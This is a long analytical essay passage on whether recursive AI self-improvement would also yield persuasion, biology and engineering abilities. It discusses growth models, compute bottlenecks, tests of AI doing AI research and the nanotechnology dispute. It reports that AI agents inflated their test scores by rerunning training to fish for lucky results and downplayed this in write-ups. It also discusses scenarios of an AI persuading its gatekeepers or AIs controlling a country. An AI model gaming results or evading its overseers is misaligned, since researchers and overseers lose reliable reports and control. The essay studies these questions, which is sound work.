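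Byrnes's argument makes the on-demand assumption but gives a mechanism for it, and the human brain shows that such a mechanism can exist. That is better evidence than anyone ever had for the n² method, but it doesn't prove as much as Byrnes needs. People do figure out industrial design, but it takes them years, with teachers, textbooks and colleagues, after a childhood spent learning simpler things. Human brains show that a general learner is possible, but they don't show that one can pick up any capability quickly or by itself.

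Byrnes's estimates go much further than what the existence proof shows. He guesses that one gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. He also guesses that once a version exists that looks irrelevant, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of work. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the same step takes millions of person-years. He bases the first guess on opinions about what the brain computes and the second mainly on the simplicity of the core.

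A simple algorithm can still be hard to find, as the 300-bit program shows. The difficulty depends on how far researchers' ideas narrow the search, and by Byrnes's own account they haven't narrowed it much. Researchers have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations based on them have no practical use.

One objection to Byrnes is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm if it existed. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly, years after they first became possible, but cites wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin as examples that did. He also compares the algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found by 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that this doesn't show the proof must be complicated, since many proofs that are elegant in hindsight took a lot of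 work to find.

A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This supports Byrnes's case because it is another example of something that people had sought for generations and that turned out to be within reach. But it also weakens his prediction that language models would help to find the new algorithm only as earlier research tools, such as Google and the programming library PyTorch, have helped. AI systems that settle famous conjectures do much more than those tools. If the core exists, AI may well find it. Byrnes says he isn't sure he would care if it did, since he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

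If Byrnes's guess about the gaming GPU is right, trials are so cheap that a great many people could have been running them for years, though he doesn't draw this conclusion. He thinks tens of thousands of actors could train such a system once they knew how. The cheaper the trials are, the more we can learn from their failure so far, at least about the ideas researchers have been trying. Byrnes can answer that those are the wrong ideas. He may be right, but then nobody knows how long it will take to find the right one.

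He expects the new approach to look unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes everything else. If he is right about that, the absence of warning signs is not evidence for or against his view, and nothing observed so far shows that the discovery is near. His estimate is probably 5 to 25 years, though he adds "but who knows really". Someone forecasting the next few decades should give the possibility some weight.

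## Whether self-improvement supplies the other capabilities

Byrnes does not say who or what will find his core algorithm. A popular answer is that AI systems will find it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that will make the next round of improvements. Good and Bostrom both rely on this process to supply capabilities that the first system lacks.

Their reasoning contains two claims that people often treat as one. The research claim is that AI becomes good at AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next. The transfer claim is that the resulting system will also be good at persuasion, biology, engineering and whatever else its plans require. Most of the published argument is about the research claim, and the transfer claim often gets no more than a sentence. An AI's plan to improve itself and then talk its way past a gatekeeper works only if both claims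 are true.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers's 2010 version of the research claim, the proportionality thesis, holds that increases in intelligence always bring "proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems". If a system that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can design another that is 10% more intelligent again, the series never ends. Multiplying intelligence by a thousand takes 73 steps of 10%, which is about six years if each step takes a month and 73 years if each takes a year. The thesis therefore needs a further premise about speed.

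Much depends on the word "always". If each step brings only nine tenths of the previous gain (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), even infinitely many steps multiply intelligence by less than 2.7 in total.

Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the example comes from a single, favourable point in the history of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that the same rate would hold through dozens of rounds of self-improvement.

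Thorstad also notices that the example switches between intelligence and design ability. He suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design an intelligent system. Chalmers can avoid this difficulty because he allows us to replace "intelligence" in the thesis with another capacity, such as design ability. But the conclusion is then only that design ability will explode, which leaves the transfer claim unsupported.

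### Thorstad's objections to explosive growth

Thorstad also disputes the broader prediction that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Exponential growth at a constant rate isn't fast enough. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even doubling every two years takes 20 years to produce one. So most advocates assume that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Growth of that kind tends not to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. In the projections Thorstad cites, population levels off at around 11 billion.

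Thorstad's main reason for expecting AI progress to slow is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace of improvement only by spending vastly more. Thorstad grants that AI systems doing research might cope better than people with a growing mass of knowledge. But he thinks the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI won't remove it.

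Bottlenecks can also limit self-improvement. A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits progress however plentiful the other inputs are. Epoch AI has divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Suppose there were sixty tasks of equal length, and AI did 54 of them instantly but couldn't speed up the other six. Those six would still take a tenth of the original time, so the whole process would run only ten times faster.

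Thorstad also argues that computing power has grown exponentially while performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction has grown only linearly. This objection depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so if a rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that grows exponentially. The odds of winning are one, though nobody has shown that either ratings or odds measure intelligence.

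The objection that new ideas get harder to find is more difficult to answer, but it's incomplete without numbers for how fast the difficulty and the research effort grow. Harder ideas slow a field down only if effort fails to keep up with the difficulty, and self-improvement is supposed to increase the effort too.

### When a self-improvement loop speeds up

A standard model from the economics of growth makes this comparison exact. Let A be the level of software, measured by how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. Suppose that AIs do all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

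A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β).

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so the loop speeds up. This is the same as r > 1, where the returns parameter r = λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time a laboratory's cumulative research effort doubles.

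Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, this is 2^(1 − r). At r = 1.2 each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and at r = 0.7 it takes 1.23 times as long. The differences build up quickly, as they do here for a first doubling of six months:

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.4 months | 39 months | 15 years |
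| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 3 months | 9 hours | 1 year |

So a self-improvement loop can speed up without exploding overnight. In Bostrom's illustrative curve, which Thorstad quotes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. In this model, that curve corresponds to an r of about 1.8. Any constant r above 1 gives infinite efficiency at some finite time, which is impossible, so r must eventually fall.

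Thorstad's semiconductor example favours his opponents. An eighteenfold rise in effort is a little over four doublings. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times, so the equivalent of r for chips was about five. If research effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated enormously despite the falling productivity. Effort grew more slowly because transistors don't do research and companies had to pay for more engineers. AI researchers that run on the chips would remove this particular limit.

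An estimate of r describes a period of past progress, so we can't infer from it how many more doublings will pass before r drops below 1.

### What r might be

For software, the estimates are closer to 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), written at Epoch AI, puts r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Epoch AI's central estimates for some other kinds of software, including computer vision, are above 1 but have wide margins of error.

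In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a median of 1.2 for r at the time when AI first automates AI research, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If β = 1, each doubling would take one and a half times as long as the last when r is 0.4, and a sixth as long when r is 3.6. They simulate many combinations of r and other uncertain quantities, such as how far software is from its physical limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

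These probabilities depend on judgement as well as measurement. To estimate r, researchers need to know how much more efficient software became and how much research it took, and both are hard to measure. Laboratories also bought far more chips during those years. If some of the progress came from having more chips for experiments, an estimate that credits it all to researchers overestimates r.

### Whether experiments need more chips

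This is the main dispute about the model. AI systems doing research need chips both to think and to run experiments, and a loop that improves only software has a fixed supply of them. Erdil and Barnett (2025), in *Most AI Value Will Come From Broad Automation, Not From R&D*, doubt that much more thinking would bring a matching increase in progress, because research also needs other inputs, such as experiments.

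Suppose we change the model so that research effort grows as A^s, where s is less than 1 because the extra researchers have to share the same chips for their experiments. The loop then speeds up only if s × r > 1. With r = 1.2, s has to be above 0.83, which means twice as many AI researchers must produce at least 78% more effective research. If they produce only 41% more (s = 0.5), r has to exceed 2.

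In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that the limit is weaker than it looks. More efficient software lets a laboratory train the same test model with less computing, so the number of experiments it can run also grows with A. In the model, this moves s back towards 1. Better researchers can also choose more informative experiments, or learn from smaller ones. The sceptic can answer that many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so the experiments that matter are those near the size of the best current models. The computing needed for these doesn't fall in the same way, because the best models keep getting bigger.

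Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. In their basic version, the two are substitutes, so a laboratory with plenty of AI researchers could manage without more chips. When they accounted for the growing size of leading models, the two became complements, and extra researchers without extra chips added little. The result therefore depends on the same assumption that the two sides dispute.

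### Tests of AI doing AI research

The model also assumes that AI can do all the research. AI systems are already very good at tasks that can be scored automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts that agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. According to The Decoder, Sol did this autonomously from a fairly underspecified prompt.

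Research also involves choosing what to try and noticing when an approach has failed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test of the whole process. Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method of post-training, the training a language model gets after learning to predict text. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

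Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods rather than found a new one. Owen (2026), in the full report of the same title, puts Fable 5's gain at 2%, which is effectively a failure.

Both systems made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten identical runs will average about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, even though nothing has improved. The transcripts show that both systems knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing.

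If AI systems doing research in a self-improvement loop report chance results as improvements and nobody checks them, the next round builds on methods that don't work. Owen and Bye found that people had to check everything.

Newer models did better, but probably not because they were more inventive. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it seems to have remembered from its training data. It searched the code it was given for the word "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild SDPO, but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 did not match the original score even when given the paper's text. These systems had trouble both coming up with good ideas and implementing them.

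Kirgis and colleagues used a different test, with no target score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments, and full internet access. Those researchers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

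The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas close to the human authors' own, but rejected them based on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. The AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

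They also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a shortage of computing power doesn't explain these failures. Such a shortage may well limit a laboratory whose AI researchers are excellent.

Both tests set a high standard. SDPO is an idea that worked, and most human attempts with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably fall short of it too. The human authors in the other test had spent months on their questions, and they knew an AI had written the papers they were grading. Two papers are also a very small sample. To check whether their software had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly every failure recurred.

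Neither result is good evidence of what AI will be unable to do in a year. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### What the laboratories report

AI could speed up research without completing whole projects, so evidence from inside the companies also matters. Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was taking over some components of the work while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had been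 rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression the following month. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks, but that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran by itself.

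The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because "recursive self-improvement" has more than one meaning. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the term often refers to full automation, with no human intervention. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help can be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep its capability index rising at the same rate, and AI may be supplying the extra effort. In the model, the rate stays constant when the growth in effort just offsets the growth in difficulty. Four releases in five weeks show that a company can turn one generation of research into products quickly, but they aren't evidence of how soon the next generation will arrive.

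Other companies describe a larger role for AI. The Decoder reports that in June Anthropic said humans made fewer than 10% of the directional decisions in its research, but that full self-improvement hadn't been achieved. This figure is hard to compare with Google DeepMind's 88%, since a person can steer a piece of code without deciding the direction of the research.

Outsiders can't easily check such figures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

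### From better AI research to everything else

Even if the research claim is true and software efficiency, A, grows a thousandfold in a year, the model has no term for persuasion, biology or engineering, so it can't be used to predict progress in them. A laboratory whose software became a thousand times as efficient could run a thousand times as many copies of a system that is bad at persuasion. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's computers raises efficiency in this way, without adding to any AI system's knowledge of biology.

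Extending the argument to the other capabilities requires the further premise that whatever improves AI research also improves ability in the domain in question, at some stated rate and without needing anything the self-improvement loop doesn't produce.

There are good reasons to think self-improvement could supply some of the other capabilities. AI researchers might discover a way to learn from fewer examples, which would also help with persuasion and biology because the same learning method can serve many subjects. Better ways to train on text have already improved models' performance in law, medicine and programming together. The AI researchers might also build a missing capability on purpose, as human engineers do. For example, they could collect records of persuasive conversations, train a system on them and test the result. This deliberate approach is the most natural reading of Bostrom's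 "new cognitive modules and skills as needed".

But learning from fewer examples still requires some examples, and deliberately building a capability requires a way to test whether it works. Software efficiency supplies neither. A laboratory could add an equation for persuasion to the model, with its own r and data supply. That r might be much lower than the one for AI research, but nobody has estimated it.

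Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over a closely related question on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how minds work could take a single AI project far ahead of the rest of the world. His favourite evidence was human evolution. Human brains have much the same general design as chimpanzees' brains and are just three or four times as large, but only humans have worked out how to reach the Moon.

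Hanson held that a mind's power comes mainly from its content, meaning the many particular facts and methods that people accumulate piece by piece. He admired Cyc, a project that had spent more than twenty years entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand. He thought a clever new design with little content would be weak, and that no single project could produce enough content alone. He also pointed to the two great accelerations in economic history, farming and industry. The groups that started them gained an advantage, but others copied or traded with them, and no single group took over the world.

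Whether the transfer claim holds depends largely on which of them is right. If Yudkowsky is right, a self-improvement loop only has to find the insights, and most other capabilities will follow with little extra work. On Hanson's view, somebody has to gather the content for every domain, and a loop that does AI research mostly gathers content about AI research.

Yudkowsky and Hanson can each find support in what has happened since. Language models use a fairly simple general design, and they have overtaken systems built on hand-entered facts, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. However, they are useless before training, and they became capable by learning from an enormous amount of text in which people had recorded what they knew. That looks more like Hanson's content, although he didn't expect a machine to pick up so much of it by predicting the next word. Several companies have also stayed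 within months of one another, whereas Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead.

The order in which capabilities have arrived is some evidence against the view that self-improvement comes first and the rest follow. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, did poorly at inventing a training method. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an August survey of public data, finds that the discovery of software security flaws has accelerated sharply and that of mathematical results somewhat. It finds no dramatic acceleration in the discovery of optimisations, the kind of discovery closest to making AI software more efficient. The survey predates OpenAI's October release of mathematical results, so it understates the acceleration in mathematics. It also covers only public discoveries, and laboratories have good reason to keep their best optimisations secret.

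AI has become very good at finding security flaws through ordinary development by large companies, with people still steering the research. Today's hacking ability therefore isn't an example of a capability that came from an intelligence explosion. But hacking is one of Bostrom's six superpowers, so showing that no explosion is under way doesn't show that AI systems lack dangerous capabilities. Programs can check an exploit or a formal proof quickly, which helps explain why AI advanced in these fields first. Progress in other domains may depend on slower feedback.

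If Bostrom's isolated AI can't persuade its gatekeepers, it is supposed to improve itself until it can, but it is in a much weaker position to do that than a large company. A single attempt at a better training method in Owen and Bye's test took 3,000 GPU-hours, or about 16 days on a machine with eight GPUs. Even if the attempt succeeded, the AI would learn more efficiently from examples but would still need examples of what persuades these particular gatekeepers.

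## Capabilities that depend on experiments, data and equipment

An AI that doesn't know what persuades a particular gatekeeper lacks a fact about the world that it can't get by thinking faster. Much of science and engineering has the same difficulty. To cure a disease or build a better battery, somebody has to find out how certain cells or materials behave, which takes equipment and time. The dispute is over how many experiments a very intelligent system would need.

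### When several explanations fit the data

Suppose each of ten genes may or may not be involved in a disease, independently of the others. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and a researcher who knows nothing else cannot rule out any of them by reasoning alone. An experiment that settles whether the first gene is involved leaves 512 combinations, and one that settles the second leaves 256. Any researcher, however intelligent, needs all ten results to identify the right combination.

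Real unknowns are rarely so independent. If the researcher can work out from known biology that gene 2 matters only when gene 1 does, they can rule out a quarter of the combinations without an experiment. We can use reasoning to rule out possibilities that conflict with what we know, but not to determine which of the remaining ones is true.

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, objects that the frames would show only an apple speeding up steadily, as it would if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship or if the ground pulled on everything with a constant force. Two apples falling side by side even look like evidence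 against gravity, because they don't visibly move towards each other. They do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure so small a force, Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built apparatus with a 160-kilogram ball and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

titotal may be attacking a stronger claim than the one in the story, which is only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity. The equations are short, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power could reach them by going through simple theories in order. But it would reach the rival theories too, and an engineer who is designing a satellite navigation system needs to know which theory is right.

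The history of relativity partly supports both sides. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that Einstein's theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful thinkers had good reason to believe it before astronomers tested it during the solar eclipse of 1919. Astronomers had known about the oddity for more than fifty years but lacked the right idea to explain it. However, they knew about it only because generations of earlier astronomers had tracked Mercury with telescopes.

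Sometimes the available data aren't enough to choose between serious theories. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Einstein's special relativity competed with Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves. At first the two theories explained the known experiments about equally well. Einstein's was simpler, but physicists learned only over time how much more fruitful it was.

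### Thinkism and the replies to it

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, gave the name "thinkism" to the idea that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website The Technium in 2017, he wrote that many people who expect an intelligence explosion believe this. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking about it. Experiments on living things take time, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He also says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

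Kelly doesn't think simulation removes the problem. A simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and someone has to test it against the real thing to check that the omission doesn't matter. He accepts that AI will speed up science significantly, but he doesn't think discoveries will be instant.

His claim about physicists goes too far, since smarter ones might well find something new in the data from existing colliders. Simulations can also benefit from leaving things out. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead by ignoring nearly everything about the Sun, Moon and planets except their masses and motions.

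Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow down even a civilisation of very fast thinkers. They compare this to a shopping trip, where a faster vehicle shortens the journey but not the time spent in the shop. But they argue that good thinkers would look for ways to spend less time on experiments. Such thinkers might realise that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test, or run many tests at once and untangle the results afterwards. They might also skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is true, as engineers did when they equipped GPS satellites to run their clocks with or without Einstein's correction.

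A clever experimental design can save a lot of time. If one of 1,024 samples is contaminated and each test takes a day, testing the samples one after another could take 1,023 days. An experimenter could instead give each sample a ten-digit binary number and test ten mixtures at once. The first mixture contains a drop of every sample whose number has 1 as its first digit, the second a drop of every sample whose number has 1 as its second digit, and so on. After one day, the ten results give the ten digits of the contaminated sample's number.

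The better experimenter has cut the time needed from almost three years to a day. But a superintelligence couldn't guarantee an answer from nine such tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 samples. It would also have to wait a day for the results, unless it found a quicker test.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as a real example of people shrinking a bottleneck. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment. If "most" means at least half, they worked more than five times as fast in those two years as in the previous eleven. People achieved this large gain with ordinary human intelligence, but the better equipment took years to develop, and the whole project still took 13 years.

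### Protein structures and a drug trial

The best-known case of AI replacing laboratory work is the prediction of protein structure. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. In a blind test in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes that had been measured but not yet made public. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, roughly as accurate as an experiment. By 2022 the company had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

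This is a problem for Kelly's view, because AlphaFold gave biologists many useful predictions of protein structures without new experiments on those proteins. It learned from about 170,000 structures that researchers had measured and placed in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. It didn't simulate the folding. DeepMind released more than a thousand predictions for each of these measured structures. But nobody could have trained AlphaFold in 1970, even with today's computers and algorithms, because the archive didn't exist.

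The development of the drug rentosertib shows what happens when such an archive doesn't exist. Insilico Medicine, a drug discovery company, used AI to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule that acts on that target. The company says this took about 18 months, and it settled on the molecule in early 2021.

Xu, Ren and colleagues reported the results of a mid-stage trial in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. They gave 71 patients either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group with the highest single daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each group had only 17 or 18 patients, so larger trials were needed before anyone could be confident that the drug worked.

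More than four years had passed since the company settled on the molecule. If AI had designed it instantly, the work up to that point would have taken a little over four years instead of nearly six. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests picturing any scientific or engineering problem as a pie chart of the things that slow it down, and argues that in many problems intelligence is not the main bottleneck. For this drug, the work after the design takes up about three quarters of the chart.

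Getting permission and finding patients took up some of those four years, and a better-organised system could do both faster. AI could also help by predicting which drugs will fail, so that companies run fewer useless trials. But observing the effects of 12 weeks of treatment takes at least 12 weeks, and no archive yet lets a program predict those effects as reliably as AlphaFold predicts protein shapes.

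### The dispute over self-replicating nanotechnology

The longest-running argument about experiments concerns self-replicating nanotechnology, machines of roughly molecular size that could build copies of themselves. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a superintelligence designs such machines mainly by thinking, gets human laboratories to make the first parts without knowing what they are for, and soon has a technology that can defeat humanity. He offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so his wider case doesn't depend on it.

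titotal looked into the state of the research in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), whose title uses Yudkowsky's phrase for machines made of a diamond-like material. A small group of scientists began working towards such machines in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial "nanofactories" by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the group's list was theoretical or computational.

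Only one experimental team joined the project, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty told titotal that his team had worked on diamond for ten months and got "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images of its surface. Without good images, the team couldn't have told whether it had succeeded in placing atoms on the surface, so it switched to silicon. titotal calls this a typical practical problem that theorists easily miss.

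The calculations also disagreed with each other. In one simulation, a tool meant to leave two carbon atoms on a surface failed four times out of five, but in a later, more advanced simulation it succeeded every time. titotal found the second result hard to believe but couldn't properly assess it, and nobody had done the experiment that would settle the question.

titotal guesses that at the current rate of research the technology is at least 60 years away, if it's possible at all. (In 1999 Yudkowsky had guessed that it would arrive by 2010 at the latest.) AI would speed up the calculations, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment.

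Several readers answered that slow progress by a few human researchers is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. Under titotal's post, the commenter kokotajlod asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He was about 95% confident that some kind of general-purpose, self-replicating nanofactory was physically possible, and put the chance that we would see one at about 50%. titotal was at least 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria was possible, but had no idea how much more impressive.

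They therefore disagreed mostly about time. titotal thought the AIs would have to work at a human pace if they relied on people in laboratories, or else wait for people to build an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. kokotajlod replied that the people would only be following instructions, and that an automated laboratory might take a year or two if a whole country was obeying the AIs. titotal doubted that a whole country could keep the secret. This version also requires much more than the original, because the AIs need control of a country before they can develop the technology that is supposed to give them power.

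kokotajlod also argued that nobody knows how many more experiments it would take, so we should spread our guesses over many orders of magnitude. A million superintelligences could do far more research than humanity has done so far, and that might be enough.

The strength of this argument depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose each tenfold increase in the number of experiments has a 5% chance of being enough, given that fewer experiments were not. A thousand times as many experiments as people have done would then have a 14% chance of success, and a million times as many would have a 26% chance. If the chance for each tenfold increase is 20%, a thousand times as many would have a 49% chance. kokotajlod said that he had made up his 50%, and that as far as he could tell titotal's figures were no better founded.

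Yudkowsky and Soares defend the scenario in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the same website, by pointing to living things. Algae are solar-powered, self-replicating factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and their numbers can double in less than a day. Evolution produced them by small accidental changes, each of which had to be useful at the time, so a designer who can plan ahead should be able to do better. This is strong evidence that remarkable machines of this size are possible, but it isn't evidence of how long they would take to develop, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a separate question.

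One of their own examples shows how much the two questions can differ. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books in the world would fit into a speck of material one two-hundredth of an inch wide. The storage element in a modern two-terabyte memory card is almost five times as wide and holds about 1/57 as much. Feynman's calculation may well be correct, but one of the world's richest industries hasn't reached his figure after more than 60 years of making storage smaller.

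In another online discussion, a participant imagined 10,000 of the smartest human engineers and scientists, immortal and with perfect memories, thinking about nanotechnology for a billion years. They could use 10³⁰ computer operations for simulations but could do practically no useful experiments. The participant gave them about a 40% chance of success. An opponent, who runs a company trying to develop the technology, said they would certainly fail. The opponent compared them to people who have a billion years to decide how many fingers somebody is holding up behind his back, and only one guess.

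The comparison with fingers understates what the thinkers could work out in principle. The number of fingers is unrelated to anything they know, as with the ten independent genes, but the behaviour of atoms follows from laws that physicists mostly know already, so the thinkers could in principle calculate it. However, an exact calculation may need far more than 10³⁰ operations. A complete quantum description of just 100 interacting particles, each with two possible states, can require 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10³⁰, so writing it down once would use all the operations the thinkers have.

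The thinkers would have to use approximations, which need far less computing. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* points out that physicists justify many of their approximations by experiment, even when they claim to be working from basic laws. Without new measurements, the thinkers could end up with two simulations that disagree, like the ones titotal describes, and be unable to tell which is right. They might still find a design that works according to every approximation they take seriously, but nobody knows whether such a design exists.

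Even if the 10,000 thinkers would succeed, this doesn't show that an AI could do the same within a few years. Together they have 10¹³ person-years of thinking. A million AIs that each think 10,000 times as fast as a person would need a thousand years to match that, unless they also think better.

Readers also disagreed about what to conclude when an example like this turns out to be doubtful. One commenter under titotal's post compared Yudkowsky's supporters to someone who insists that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, then says it will hit a sandbar instead when an expert says the boilers are fine. The ship may still sink, but the commenter thought we should now be at least slightly less worried. Another replied that the original fear was of a saboteur, and that exploding boilers were only one example of what a saboteur might do. Both comments are reasonable, but the second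 assumes the saboteur has plenty of other methods, and each of those needs its own evidence.

### Practice that only the outside world can provide

Many capabilities require experiments on other people, trying something and seeing how they respond. Reed uses this fact as the basis of his case against the "natural inference" from automated AI research to general superintelligence. *The Goodhart Singularity* is named after Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Reed predicts that an AI improving itself against tests inside a data centre would score better and better and seem to be approaching superintelligence, but that the improvement wouldn't carry over to the outside world.

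Reed starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they can practise. The internet contains an enormous amount of computer code, which is the actual work of programming, but for most other jobs it contains only commentary and advice. He compares learning from this material to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. A common reply is that future systems will learn far more from each example, but Reed points out that this doesn't help when there are no relevant examples.

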